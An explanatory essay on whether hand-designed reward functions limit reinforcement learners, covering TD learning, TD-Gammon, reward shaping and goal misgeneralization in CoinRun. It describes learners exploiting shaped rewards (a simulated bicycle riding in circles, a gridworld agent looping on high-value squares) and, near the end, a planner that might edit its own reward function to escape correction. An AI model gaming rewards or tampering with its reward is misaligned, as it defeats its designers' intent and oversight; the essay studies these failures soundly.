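# Do hand-designed reward functions limit what reinforcement learners can acquire?

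## What is a reward function, and in what ways could it limit a learner?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on the field, contrasts this with supervised learning, in which a supervisor supplies the correct answer for every training example.

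A reward function is the rule that turns events into numbers for the learner to maximize. A person usually writes it, and it is often only a line or two long. Researchers disagree about whether such a short rule limits what the learner can acquire. *Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. The backgammon program TD-Gammon had already reached expert play from little more than the results of its own games. Engineers who write reward functions tend to be less optimistic, because a reward that looks sensible often trains behavior they didn't intend, or fails to train anything.

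### The parts of the problem

Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the parts of a reinforcement learning problem with a mobile robot that collects empty soda cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. At each time step the learner observes a state, here the battery's charge, which is either high or low. It then picks an action: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or drive back to the charger. One step later it receives a reward and enters a new state. The reward is +1 for each can and −3 if the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the robot. The learner's rule for choosing actions is its policy. One complete policy for this robot is to search when the charge is high and recharge when it is low.

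Many tasks break into episodes, such as games of chess or trips through a maze, each with an end and a fresh start. A reward that arrives only when the episode ends is a terminal reward. The learner tries to maximize not the next reward but the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones usually counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a can the robot collects on the next step counts as 1, and the same can two steps later counts as 0.81. Because the whole sum matters, a good policy will sometimes give up immediate reward. For example, driving to the charger earns nothing but avoids the −3.

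Barto (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that a well-posed problem needs only a bounded reward function that maps states (or states and actions) to numbers, which can come from any source. A programmer may write the function, an automatic search may find it, or the learner's own surprise may generate it. Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as external to the learner even when it happens inside the same body, because a learner that could set its own reward at will would have no task left.

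For chess, they recommend a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. They warn against rewarding captured pieces or control of the centre, because the program might then find a way to take pieces but lose the game. The reward should specify what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A well-made reward therefore deliberately contains almost no information about how to play chess, and the program has to get that knowledge from somewhere else.

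### How a reward at the end spreads backwards

A reward function is different from a value function, which is a learned estimate of the return to expect from a given state. A chess position in the middle of a game earns a reward of 0 even if it will almost certainly lead to a win, but a useful value function gives that position a high value. Values depend on rewards because they predict them, but the learner uses values to choose its actions.

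The obvious way to learn a value is to wait for the end of the episode and compare the prediction with the return that actually followed. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. Sutton and Barto's chapter on it, *Temporal-Difference Learning*, has a driver who expects to get home in 30 minutes and after 25 is still stuck on the highway, with another 25 to go by the latest guess. The driver need not arrive before concluding that 30 was too low. The later prediction, 50 minutes in all, is already a better target than the earlier one. As a formula, the simplest version, TD(0), reads:

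V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

The expression in brackets is the TD error, the gap between the old prediction and the reward just received plus the next prediction. The step size α sets how much of that gap each update closes.

Take a chain of three states in which A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads to the end. The only reward is 1, on the last step. All values start at 0, the step size is 0.5, and there is no discount (γ = 1).

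| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After episode 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After episode 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After episode 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

In the first episode, the steps from A to B and from B to C change nothing, because the reward and all the predictions are 0. Only C's value changes, moving halfway from 0 to 1. In the second episode, B's value moves halfway from 0 to C's value of 0.5, and then C's value moves halfway from 0.5 to 1. A's value first changes in the third episode, when it moves halfway from 0 to B's value at that point, 0.25. With more episodes, all three values approach 1, the true return from each state.

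The TD errors in the third episode are 0.25 at A, 0.5 at B and 0.25 at C. They add up to 1, which is the difference between the return of 1 and the value of 0 predicted for A at the start of the episode. TD learning has spread the prediction error from a single terminal reward across the steps of the episode.

On this chain, TD(0) is slower than waiting until the end of each episode to update the values, which would have put all three at 0.875 after three episodes. TD(0) has the advantage when experiences overlap. If the learner now starts from a new state, D, which leads to B, a single step raises V(D) from 0 to 0.25 before any reward arrives, because B's value already reflects what usually follows. Sutton and Barto's driver is in the same position after moving to a new office but joining the old highway. The learner can also use the values to choose between actions. If another exit from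 A led to a dead end worth 0, the learner would have reason to choose B, worth 0.5, even though neither step gives a reward.

### Two meanings of "critic"

Researchers use the word "critic" for two different things, and much of the disagreement about what rewards can teach comes from confusing the two.

In current usage, the critic is the learned value function. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), a review, describes the usual actor-critic design: the actor selects actions, the critic estimates their value, and the actor uses the resulting TD error to improve its policy. In an older usage, the critic is whatever issues the reward. *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010), a University of Massachusetts technical report, describes an agent whose actor learns throughout its lifetime while its critic, which maps states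 to reward, stays fixed. The "critic optimization" in the title therefore refers to a search for better reward functions, not to value learning.

The word "critic" can mean either the source of primary reward or a learned predictor of it. *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* (Barto, 1995) includes both in its diagram of the critic. A fixed critic supplies primary reward, which evolution wired in and the animal does not have to learn, and an adaptive critic learns to predict that reward. By 2012, Barto was using a footnote to distinguish the two meanings, but they are still sometimes mixed. The forum post *Human preferences as RL critic values* uses the learned sense in its title, but its passage on instincts describes the critic system as deriving reward from sources that may include curiosity and social approval.

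The claim that an actor can never become better than its critic allows is ambiguous, because "critic" can mean either the reward function or the value function. The reward function is a fixed rule that somebody wrote before training began, whereas the value function is an estimate that improves during training, so evidence that one limits the actor is not evidence that the other does. Calling them the "reward function" and the "learned critic" avoids the ambiguity.

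An experiment by Dabney and Barto shows that reward and value are not interchangeable. They built a grid of three rooms with a goal square and computed the optimal value function, which correctly predicts the return under the best possible policy. They then used those values as the reward for a new learner. It failed to outperform a learner trained on random negative rewards, and it spent most of its time at a single square that was not the goal, apparently because it had found a loop of states with high rewards. A square near the goal has a high value because the goal is close, and a learner that receives this value as reward can collect it repeatedly without reaching the goal. The learner did well when they instead combined the task's own reward with a reward based on the change in value from one step to the next.

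### Four possible limits

A reward function can set the direction of learning without describing any of the skill to be learned, as a thought experiment shows. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Suppose an engineer sets it to learn the board game Reversi and swaps the two signs, an edit of a couple of characters. The program should now become superhuman at losing. Because its opponent is a copy also trained to lose, playing badly would not be enough, and the program would have to work out the traps and theory of what is in effect a different game. Neither version of the reward contains any information about corners, tempo or sacrifices.

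A short reward therefore does not by itself limit what a learner can acquire. It could still limit the learner through what it expresses, whether the learner ever discovers it, how much information it carries, or what goals the learner has after training. These four limits call for different remedies.

Expression concerns which policy is best under the reward, regardless of how the learner finds it. In Go, a win-or-lose reward values a half-point victory the same as a forty-point one, so even a perfect learner has no reason to prefer the larger margin, and more practice will not change that. A designer who wants big wins has to write a different reward. The Go program KataGo adds a hand-tuned bonus for them, and Pasqualini, Parton and colleagues (2022) discuss the choice between the two kinds of reward in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games*.

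Discovery can fail even when the reward expresses exactly what the designer wants. Suppose a lock has twenty two-position switches and gives a reward of 1 only when all twenty are set correctly. Random attempts succeed about once in a million. Until the first success, every reward is 0, so every value and TD error stays at 0 and the learner's chance of success doesn't improve. Dabney and Barto thought that rewarding only the achievement of the task was "not practical beyond toy problems". This is too strong as a general statement, and TD-Gammon had already contradicted it. But rewards are easier to find in backgammon, because one side always wins when a program plays itself to the end, so the learner encounters a reward in every game.

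Rewards can provide little information even in games that always end. A chess program that loses after forty moves receives −1 whether it made one disastrous mistake on move twelve or played a little too passively throughout. As Barto noted in 1995, feedback of this kind evaluates behaviour without indicating what the learner should have done instead. The learner has to find that out by trying alternatives and comparing results over many games. This primarily slows learning. Given enough games, the learner will be able to distinguish good moves from bad ones despite the noise, though running that many games may be too expensive.

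Goals are the least obvious of the four. Suppose an engineer trains a robot to leave buildings, with a reward of 1 for getting out, and every exit in the training buildings happens to have a green door. "Go to the exit" and "go to the green door" then earn the same return in every episode. In a new building that has a cupboard with a green door, the robot may navigate skillfully to the cupboard instead of the exit. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The reward was correct, easy to find, and frequent. Rewriting it would not help, since any reward given only for leaving would score the two policies equally in the training buildings. It would help to add a few cupboards with green doors to those buildings.

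## How did TD-Gammon get from a win-or-lose signal to expert play?

Gerald Tesauro developed TD-Gammon at IBM in the early 1990s. The program played against itself and received a reward only at the end of each game, yet within a few years it was playing close to the level of the best humans. It had therefore acquired skill that nobody had written into its reward function.

Backgammon is a race in which two players move fifteen checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points, as the dice allow. The first to take all fifteen off the board wins. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker, called a blot, sends it back to the beginning of its route. Two or more checkers on a point block the opponent from landing there. A player who wins before the opponent has taken off a single checker scores a gammon, which counts double. Each turn has 21 possible rolls with about 20 legal moves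 for each, so there are several hundred continuations, compared with 30 or 40 in chess. Programs of the time therefore couldn't search far ahead and had to judge positions well.

### How the program worked

The program's value function is a neural network. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro (1992) gave the network 198 inputs, which describe only the position. Each point on the board has four inputs per colour. Three register one, two or three checkers, and the fourth counts any beyond three. The remaining six inputs cover hit checkers waiting to re-enter, checkers already off the board, and whose turn it is.

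These inputs feed up to 40 hidden units, which in turn feed four outputs. The outputs estimate the probabilities of a plain win for White (p₁), a gammon for White (p₂), a plain win for Black (p₃) and a gammon for Black (p₄). White's expected score is then:

p₁ + 2p₂ − p₃ − 2p₄

The program lists every legal play for the roll, scores the position each one leads to, and picks the best for the side whose turn it is. It has no separate policy to train. Suppose one of White's moves leads to estimates of 0.50, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.10, and another to 0.40, 0.18, 0.34 and 0.08. The first should win 60% of games and the second only 58%, but the program plays the second because it is worth 0.26 points rather than 0.20. The same network plays both colours from the first game, when its weights and moves are random.

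After each move the program adjusts the weights by a rule called TD(λ), which Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, writes as:

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ, summed over k = 1 to t

Here w is the weights, Yₜ is the prediction at move t, and ∇Yₖ is the change in the weights that would most quickly raise the prediction at move k. The difference Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ is the TD error. It contains no reward because none arrives in mid-game. TD(0), the rule in the three-state chain, corrects only the latest prediction, whereas TD(λ) also corrects earlier ones, multiplying the correction by λ for each move back. Tesauro set λ to 0.7 and the step size α to 0.1. If White's estimated chance of winning drops from 0.60 to 0.45 after Black's reply, the position just before the reply gets the full correction, the position three moves earlier about a third of it, and the position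 ten moves earlier about 3%.

When the game ends, the actual result z replaces the next prediction. In the simplest version, z is 1 if White has won and 0 if Black has. With four outputs, z records which of the four results occurred. This gives slightly more information than win or lose, but the extra distinction comes from the rules. Tesauro's network had no intermediate goals, whereas Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which also learned by self-play, needed the intermediate goal of material advantage.

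### Learning from the bare board

Tesauro did not expect this to work on the full game. Two random players need hundreds or even thousands of moves to finish a game that competent players finish in 50 or 60. There was also no theoretical guarantee that a network learning from its own changing play would settle on anything sensible. He ran the experiment as a reference point for better methods.

Within a few thousand games, the networks learned to hit the opponent's lone checkers, avoid leaving their own exposed, and occupy new points. Later they learned ideas that depend on context. For example, the 7 point is useful early in a game because it blocks the opponent and gives incoming checkers a place to land, but it becomes a liability once a player's other checkers are home.

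The best network had 40 hidden units and trained for 200,000 games, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation. It won 66.2% of 10,000 games against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program typical of commercial products. Untrained networks won about 1%. Tesauro estimated that human beginners would win about 40%, decent intermediate players 60% and experts 75%.

Tesauro also used supervised learning to train networks of the same design to reproduce a human expert's choices in more than 15,000 positions. The best of these won 59.4% of its games against Gammontool and lost to the best self-taught network by 45% to 55% over 10,000 games. However, the expert-trained networks found the correct move more often on a fixed set of test positions. Tesauro suggested that imitating an expert can lead a program into positions it can't play well, while a program that learns from its own games at least trains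 on the kinds of positions its own play produces.

The network's probability estimates were typically off by about 10%, even though the best move is often better than the alternatives by 1% or less. This did little harm because the positions compared on any one turn are so similar that their errors are roughly equal and mostly cancel when the program ranks the moves.

The network was weakest in the race that follows once the two sides have passed each other. It chose the right move in only about 65% of racing positions, well below networks trained on races alone. The matches against Gammontool did not reveal this weakness because Gammontool's own algorithm played the race for both sides. The network played the race poorly even though this phase is closest to the reward, and Tesauro concluded that the encoding and the design of the network mattered more than the distance to the final result.

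### How much did people put in?

Tesauro's previous program, Neurogammon, had won the backgammon championship at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. It learned from recorded expert games, and its input included both the raw board and hand-made features. These features are numbers calculated from the position to measure things experts care about, such as the strength of a blockade or the chance that the opponent will hit a lone checker. The self-taught network had neither the features nor the expert games, and it won 50% of 10,000 games against Neurogammon.

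Tesauro, in the conference version of *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, then gave Neurogammon's features to a self-taught network with 80 hidden units and trained it for more than 300,000 games. It won 73% against Gammontool and nearly 60% against Neurogammon, and networks of this kind became the basis of TD-Gammon 1.0. The four win rates against Gammontool allow a rough comparison of what the features and the training method each contributed:

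| | Raw board only | Raw board plus features |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert moves | 59.4% | 65% (Neurogammon) |
| Trained by self-play | 66.2% | 73% |

Adding the features raises the score by about 6 or 7 percentage points in either row, and switching to self-play raises it by about 7 or 8 in either column. The network that scored 73% was also larger and trained for longer than the one that scored 66.2%, so the features may not account for all of that gain.

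The finished TD-Gammon therefore owed a good deal to human knowledge. In *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, Tesauro (1994) rated the raw-board network a strong intermediate player and the version with features almost the equal of the world's best. But the knowledge came in through the inputs. A feature for the chance of being hit saves the network from calculating that chance, but the network still had to learn from the results of games how much risk was worth taking. Since the reward was the same with and without features, the reward alone cannot have held the raw-board network at an intermediate level.

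Even the raw encoding helped. One input registers a lone checker on a point and another registers a pair, so the network can represent "blots are bad" and "points are good" with a single weight for each location. Tesauro found that a weighted sum of such inputs plays better than a typical human beginner. He doubted that the same would hold in chess or Go, where the value of a piece depends more on the pieces around it.

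People also designed how the program used the doubling cube, which lets a player offer to double the stakes during a game. TD-Gammon never trained with the cube. Instead, Tesauro fed the program's estimates into a doubling formula from the 1970s.

### What the experts learned from it

Versions 2.0 and 2.1 trained for longer and also searched two plies deep, where a ply is one side's turn. The wiki article *TD Gammon* describes the search. The program first discards moves that score badly at a glance, then checks each survivor against all 21 rolls the opponent could make and averages the results. Tesauro reported these scores against leading players:

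| Version | Search | Opponents | Games | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 1 ply | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 points |
| 2.0 (1992) | 2 plies | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 points |
| 2.1 | 2 plies | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 point |

These samples are small, and the doubling cube adds noise. In 1998, version 3.1, which searched three plies, lost an exhibition match to Davis by 8 points after losing 32 on a single unwise double.

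The experts' analysis is better evidence. Robertie, a two-time world champion, judged that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans, with minor faults in its endgame and doubling. Kit Woolsey, then one of the ten best players in the world, went through dozens of its games and called its positional judgement "far better than mine". *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) claimed that with shallow search the program surpassed every human player.

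TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For thirty years, nearly every expert who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had used the 1 to move a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. This move, called slotting, risks the opponent hitting the exposed checker. TD-Gammon rated it better to split its two rearmost checkers. After Robertie published the program's analysis in 1992, a few top players tried the split and did well with it in tournaments. By 1995, slotting with these rolls had almost disappeared from tournament play.

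A second case comes from the 1988 World Cup final. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon chose a different play and estimated that it was better by nearly a tenth of a point.

That figure comes from a rollout, in which a program plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. TD-Gammon did the rollout itself, so a weakness in its play could have biased the figure. The opening moves are the stronger example because people tested them against one another.

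A more detailed reward might have done harm. An expert in the 1980s who wanted to speed up training by rewarding good openings would have rewarded slotting.

### Was temporal-difference learning necessary?

Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair of Brandeis University suspected that TD learning was getting too much of the credit. Pollack and Blair, in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* (1996), trained a similar network without TD learning and without backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each weight. Their network had 197 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, all of them zero at the start. They used hill-climbing, which repeats three steps:

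1. Add random noise to the weights of the current champion to create a challenger.
2. Play two pairs of games between them, using the same dice for both games of a pair but swapping the order of play.
3. If the challenger wins three of the four games, move the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

The small step protects a good champion from a challenger that won by luck. As training went on, Pollack and Blair raised the requirement to five wins out of six and then to seven out of eight.

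After 100,000 rounds the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a public benchmark program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Pollack and Blair's best players reached about 45%. They took this to be roughly the strength of Tesauro's 1992 networks and concluded that TD learning had not been essential. In a longer version of the paper, *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), they conceded that TD learning gave "some advantage". They also reported that only one of ten repeat runs produced a competitive player under the original schedule, but all ten did once they tied the increases in difficulty to how often challengers were winning.

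Tesauro (1998) replied in the same journal with *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, which reported the first tests of his 1992 networks against Pubeval. The network with 20 hidden units, the same number as Pollack and Blair's, won 55.7% of its games, and the one with 40 won 60.2%. He estimated that the gap between 40–45% and 56% amounts to 400 to 550 points on the rating scale for human players, about the distance from an average player to a world-class one. His network achieved this result even though it had learned to play for gammons, which earn nothing extra in a test that counts only wins.

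Tesauro also repeated the hill-climbing experiment, and his network won at most 41% of its games against Pubeval. Its weights stayed so small that it computed little more than a weighted sum of its inputs. Pubeval is also built from weighted sums, so a network that had learned how the value of one feature depends on others should have beaten it. Tesauro's working hypothesis was that hill-climbing had found only the simple part of backgammon strategy.

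Tesauro's test clearly refuted the claim that the two methods had reached similar levels of play. His explanation is plausible but less certain, and he left open whether hill-climbing would have got further with more time or a smaller network. Other forms of artificial evolution have done better against the same benchmark, Pubeval. The best program in *GP-Gammon* (2005), which used genetic programming, won 58% of 1,000 games against it. Still, Pollack and Blair showed that backgammon and self-play together can take a network from all-zero weights to respectable play under a very crude learning rule.

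The dispute is about the learning rule, since both sides used the same kind of signal. Pollack and Blair described their method as free of reinforcement learning, but it still used who had won to decide every change to the weights. Their result therefore doesn't support the idea that final outcomes provide too little information to learn from. TD learning produced considerably more skill from those outcomes because of what a learned critic can add.

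Pollack and Blair's players did have one limit that came from the reward itself, as with the winning margin in Go. The selection rule counted a gammon as an ordinary win or loss, and they traced several weaknesses in the finished player to this.

### What backgammon contributed

Tesauro thought the dice helped in three ways. First, they push the learner into positions it would never have chosen, whereas a program that teaches itself a game without chance can settle into a narrow style that works only against itself. Researchers had already seen this in checkers and Go, and later self-play systems for such games needed other sources of variety. Second, the dice help every game end, since pieces move only forwards unless the opponent hits them. Without this property, two random players might repeat the same moves forever and never receive a reward. Third, chance makes the value of a position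 change gradually as pieces move, which suits a neural network better than the abrupt changes between win, draw and loss in perfectly played chess.

Pollack and Blair pointed out that dice alone are not enough. Monopoly has them too, but an early lead in property tends to grow until the game is effectively over, whereas one roll can turn a backgammon game around. They had their best network play itself and estimated each side's probability of winning from many positions. It typically stayed between about 15% and 85% while the two sides were still in contact. An early mistake rarely made the result certain, so later moves could still affect it and the learner could still learn from them.

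To test what self-play adds, they also trained networks against fixed opponents taken from three stages of their original run. Against the weakest opponent, learning was fast at first, then slowed as the learner began to win most of its games. Against the strongest, learning was very slow at first because the learner almost never won. A network that trained against itself did better than all the networks trained against fixed opponents, since its opponent improved at the same rate and kept its chance of winning near 50%.

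TD-Gammon's terminal reward did not limit its skill to the level of its designer or of the experts whose games had trained Neurogammon, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The rules of backgammon are complete, so a win in simulation is a real win. Every game ends in a result, and self-play supplies an opponent of matching strength at every stage. A backgammon program can also play as many training games as computing time allows. Tesauro noted that a program learning to trade in a financial market might have only a fixed amount of historical data.

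## Can a learned critic teach more than the reward contains?

TD-Gammon received a reward only at the end of each game, but its value function scored every position, so the program had far more guidance than the reward supplied directly. However, the value function learned its scores from those final results, which limits what its guidance can change.

### What a critic converges to

During training, a learned critic moves towards the expected return from each state under the learner's current policy, π:

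Vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

Gₜ is the return, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes while the learner follows π. This average depends only on the reward, the policy and the task. If an engineer flips the sign of every reward, the correct values for the same policy flip sign too.

The critic's target changes as the policy improves. If Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot keeps searching on a low battery, it often runs out of power and receives a penalty of −3, which lowers the value of a low charge. Once the robot learns to recharge, that value rises, even though the reward function is the same.

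A perfect critic would make a learner improve faster without changing which policy is best, because the best policy is the one with the highest return and the critic only predicts returns.

A learned critic can still help a great deal. When a chess program loses after forty moves, the result alone counts equally against all of them. If the program blundered on move twelve, a good critic's estimate of the program's chances of winning might drop from 0.5 to 0.1 there and decline slowly afterwards, so most of the correction applies to that move.

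A critic also reduces noise in the learning signal. Suppose one move wins 60% of games and another wins 50%. A learner that uses only final results needs about 200 games with each move to clearly distinguish the difference from luck. An accurate critic provides both win rates immediately. It had to learn them from earlier games, but those games could have reached the same positions by many routes, so each game helps with many comparisons.

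If the critic is a neural network, it also estimates the value of positions the learner has never encountered, based on their resemblance to familiar ones. The critic can guide a search as well. A program that looks three moves ahead has to evaluate the position where it stops, and it can use the critic's estimate because the reward there is 0 in mid-game.

All of this reduces the experience a learner needs, which can determine whether it makes any progress when experience is limited. It adds no outside information about what the designer wants. A reward model trained on human judgements does add such information, but it then serves as the reward.

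### Adding advance knowledge to the reward

Engineers who already know roughly which states are promising often build that knowledge into the reward as a bonus for progress. This is called reward shaping, and it can go badly wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalize it for riding away, the learner rode in circles. On each lap, it earned the bonus while moving toward the goal, then returned to where it had started without penalty.

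Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of shaping to the form of the bonus and found a form that is safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For each step from s to the next state s′, the learner receives its usual reward plus:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof takes only a few lines. Along a path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the additions contribute this much to the return:

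[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The learner's actions can't affect where it starts, so the added terms change every policy's return by the same amount and don't change how the policies rank. In a task that never ends, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards 0 if the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1.

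In the earlier chain of A, B, C and the end, give the four states potentials of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 0, with no discount:

| Step | Task reward | Addition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 1/3 − 0 = 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B to C | 0 | 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C to end | 1 | 0 − 2/3 = −2/3 | 1/3 |

The learner now gets feedback on its first step, but the return from A is still 1. If the chain also allowed a step back from B to A, that step would give a reward of −1/3 and cancel the gain from going forward. Likewise, if the bicycle's potential is minus its distance to the goal, the reward it gains on the half-lap toward the goal cancels the reward it loses on the other half, again with no discount.

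Setting the potential to zero at the end keeps the learner from preferring a dead end to the real goal. If A also led to a dead end with a potential of 2, a learner could gain 2 by going there, which is more than it would get for reaching the goal, and no later step would subtract it.

The theorem also explains why Dabney and Barto's learner did well once they rewarded the change in value instead of the value itself. The learner then got no extra reward for going round in a loop.

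Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, no other kind of change is safe for every task. A designer who makes another kind of change needs to know more about the task. Even so, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a humanoid robot learning to run, notes that most successes in robot learning have relied on direct bonuses without this guarantee.

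### Shaping as a first guess

Potential-based shaping gives the learner nothing that better starting values would not. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners that store Q-values, which are estimates of the return from taking a particular action in a particular state. One receives the shaping additions along with the task's reward, while the other receives only the task's reward but starts with the potential Φ(s) added to every Q-value for state s.

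Given the same experience, both learners make identical corrections at every step. On the chain's first step, the shaped learner's values start at 0, and the bonus gives it an error of 1/3. The other learner gets no bonus but has the same error, because its value for B starts at 1/3. Nearly all standard ways of choosing actions depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state, so the two learners also act alike.

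A poor potential is therefore as harmful as poor starting values. Wiewiora warned that when starting values are too low, the time a learner needs to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. The best policy stays the same, but the learner may never get close to it.

Ng, Harada and Russell suggested that the ideal potential would be the optimal value function. Every state's best shaped value would then be 0, and any mistake would immediately show up as a loss. But computing this potential requires solving the task first. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) instead used the learner's current critic, multiplied by a constant, and found that this sped up training on Atari video games. The extra reward came entirely from the critic, so it contained no new information about the games.

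The proof that the method converges covers only a narrow range of constants. With a discount factor of 0.99, the proof requires a constant below about 0.005, but a value of about 2 worked best across 40 Atari games. The speed-up is therefore an experimental result that the theory doesn't yet explain.

### CoinRun

Real critics are inaccurate, especially in situations unlike their training. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin, the only source of reward.

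In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an actor-critic learner on 100,000 generated game levels for 200 million time steps. Each level had a coin that gave a reward of 10 and always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The learner still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

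The reward function was correct throughout. In training, getting the coin and getting to the end earned the same return on every level, just as reaching the exit and reaching the green door did for the robot leaving buildings.

Langosco and colleagues also tested the critic. They fed it 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. Its value estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then let the character pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be. The learner ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, so the policy had learned to move right, while the critic had attached value to the wall.

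This learner used its critic only to adjust its policy during training, not while playing, so the high value at the wall could not make it turn back. The mismatch also means correcting the critic alone might not have fixed the policy.

In a related test, the same researchers rewarded a learner for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It's hard to call this a mistake, because the learner could have earned the training reward by following either colour or shape.

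### What later work found

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) retrained a standard learner and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.50%. The trained learner had evidently collected most of its coins by running into them as it moved right.

Their own method used unrewarded play on the new levels to produce two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. After a person chose one and the learner trained on it, the learner got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A single choice by a person supplied information that 200 million steps of correct reward had not, although the algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check.

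Changing the training levels can also supply the missing information. Langosco's group found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the learner could then handle coins placed anywhere.

Such small changes are not always enough. If the coin is somewhere other than the end of the level in 1% of levels, a learner that always runs to the end still gets at least 99% of the possible reward. Ordinary training never reaches a perfect policy, so it may stop there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proved a general version of this and tested it in three maze games. In one, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese that usually lies in the top left corner. The wrong goal, reaching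 the corner, persisted until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. A second game also needed about 10%, while 1% was enough in the third.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained the mouse on levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the learner gets. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so this method picks out those informative levels and repeats them. In the corner game, it worked when only 1% of levels were of this kind. However, it depends on good estimates of regret, and in a game with keys and chests one version did worse than ordinary training. They kept the reward function the same throughout and changed only how often the learner met each kind of level.

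What a learner pursues also depends on its earlier training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 learners to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them on a new target object. They later tested each learner on 276 pairs of objects, nearly all of them new combinations. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the learner would choose more often in 89.73% of the others.

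After the second stage, agents still had some preference for features of the first target, even when the second reward was unrelated to those features. Shape generally affected their choices more than colour did, the opposite of the yellow gem result. So guessing from one experiment which of two goals a network will learn is risky.

### Plans that outrun experience

A learner that plans depends on its critic more directly than the CoinRun learner did. It imagines the results of several possible actions and has to choose among them before it receives any reward. Steven Byrnes, who studies how future AI might work like the brain, argues in the forum post *Reward Function Design* that such a learner judges its plans by the value function, not the reward function. Training keeps the two close in familiar situations, but an inventive plan almost by definition leads to unfamiliar ones.

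If the critic overrates a plan, the learner tries it, gets a disappointing reward and lowers the estimate. This is usually harmless, but Byrnes points out that some plans, such as editing the reward function, prevent any later correction. If the critic underrates a plan, the learner avoids it and never finds out, so the error can last indefinitely.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a partial safeguard, a learned estimator that rejects unsuitable targets before the learner pursues them. But the estimator also has to evaluate situations it has never encountered.

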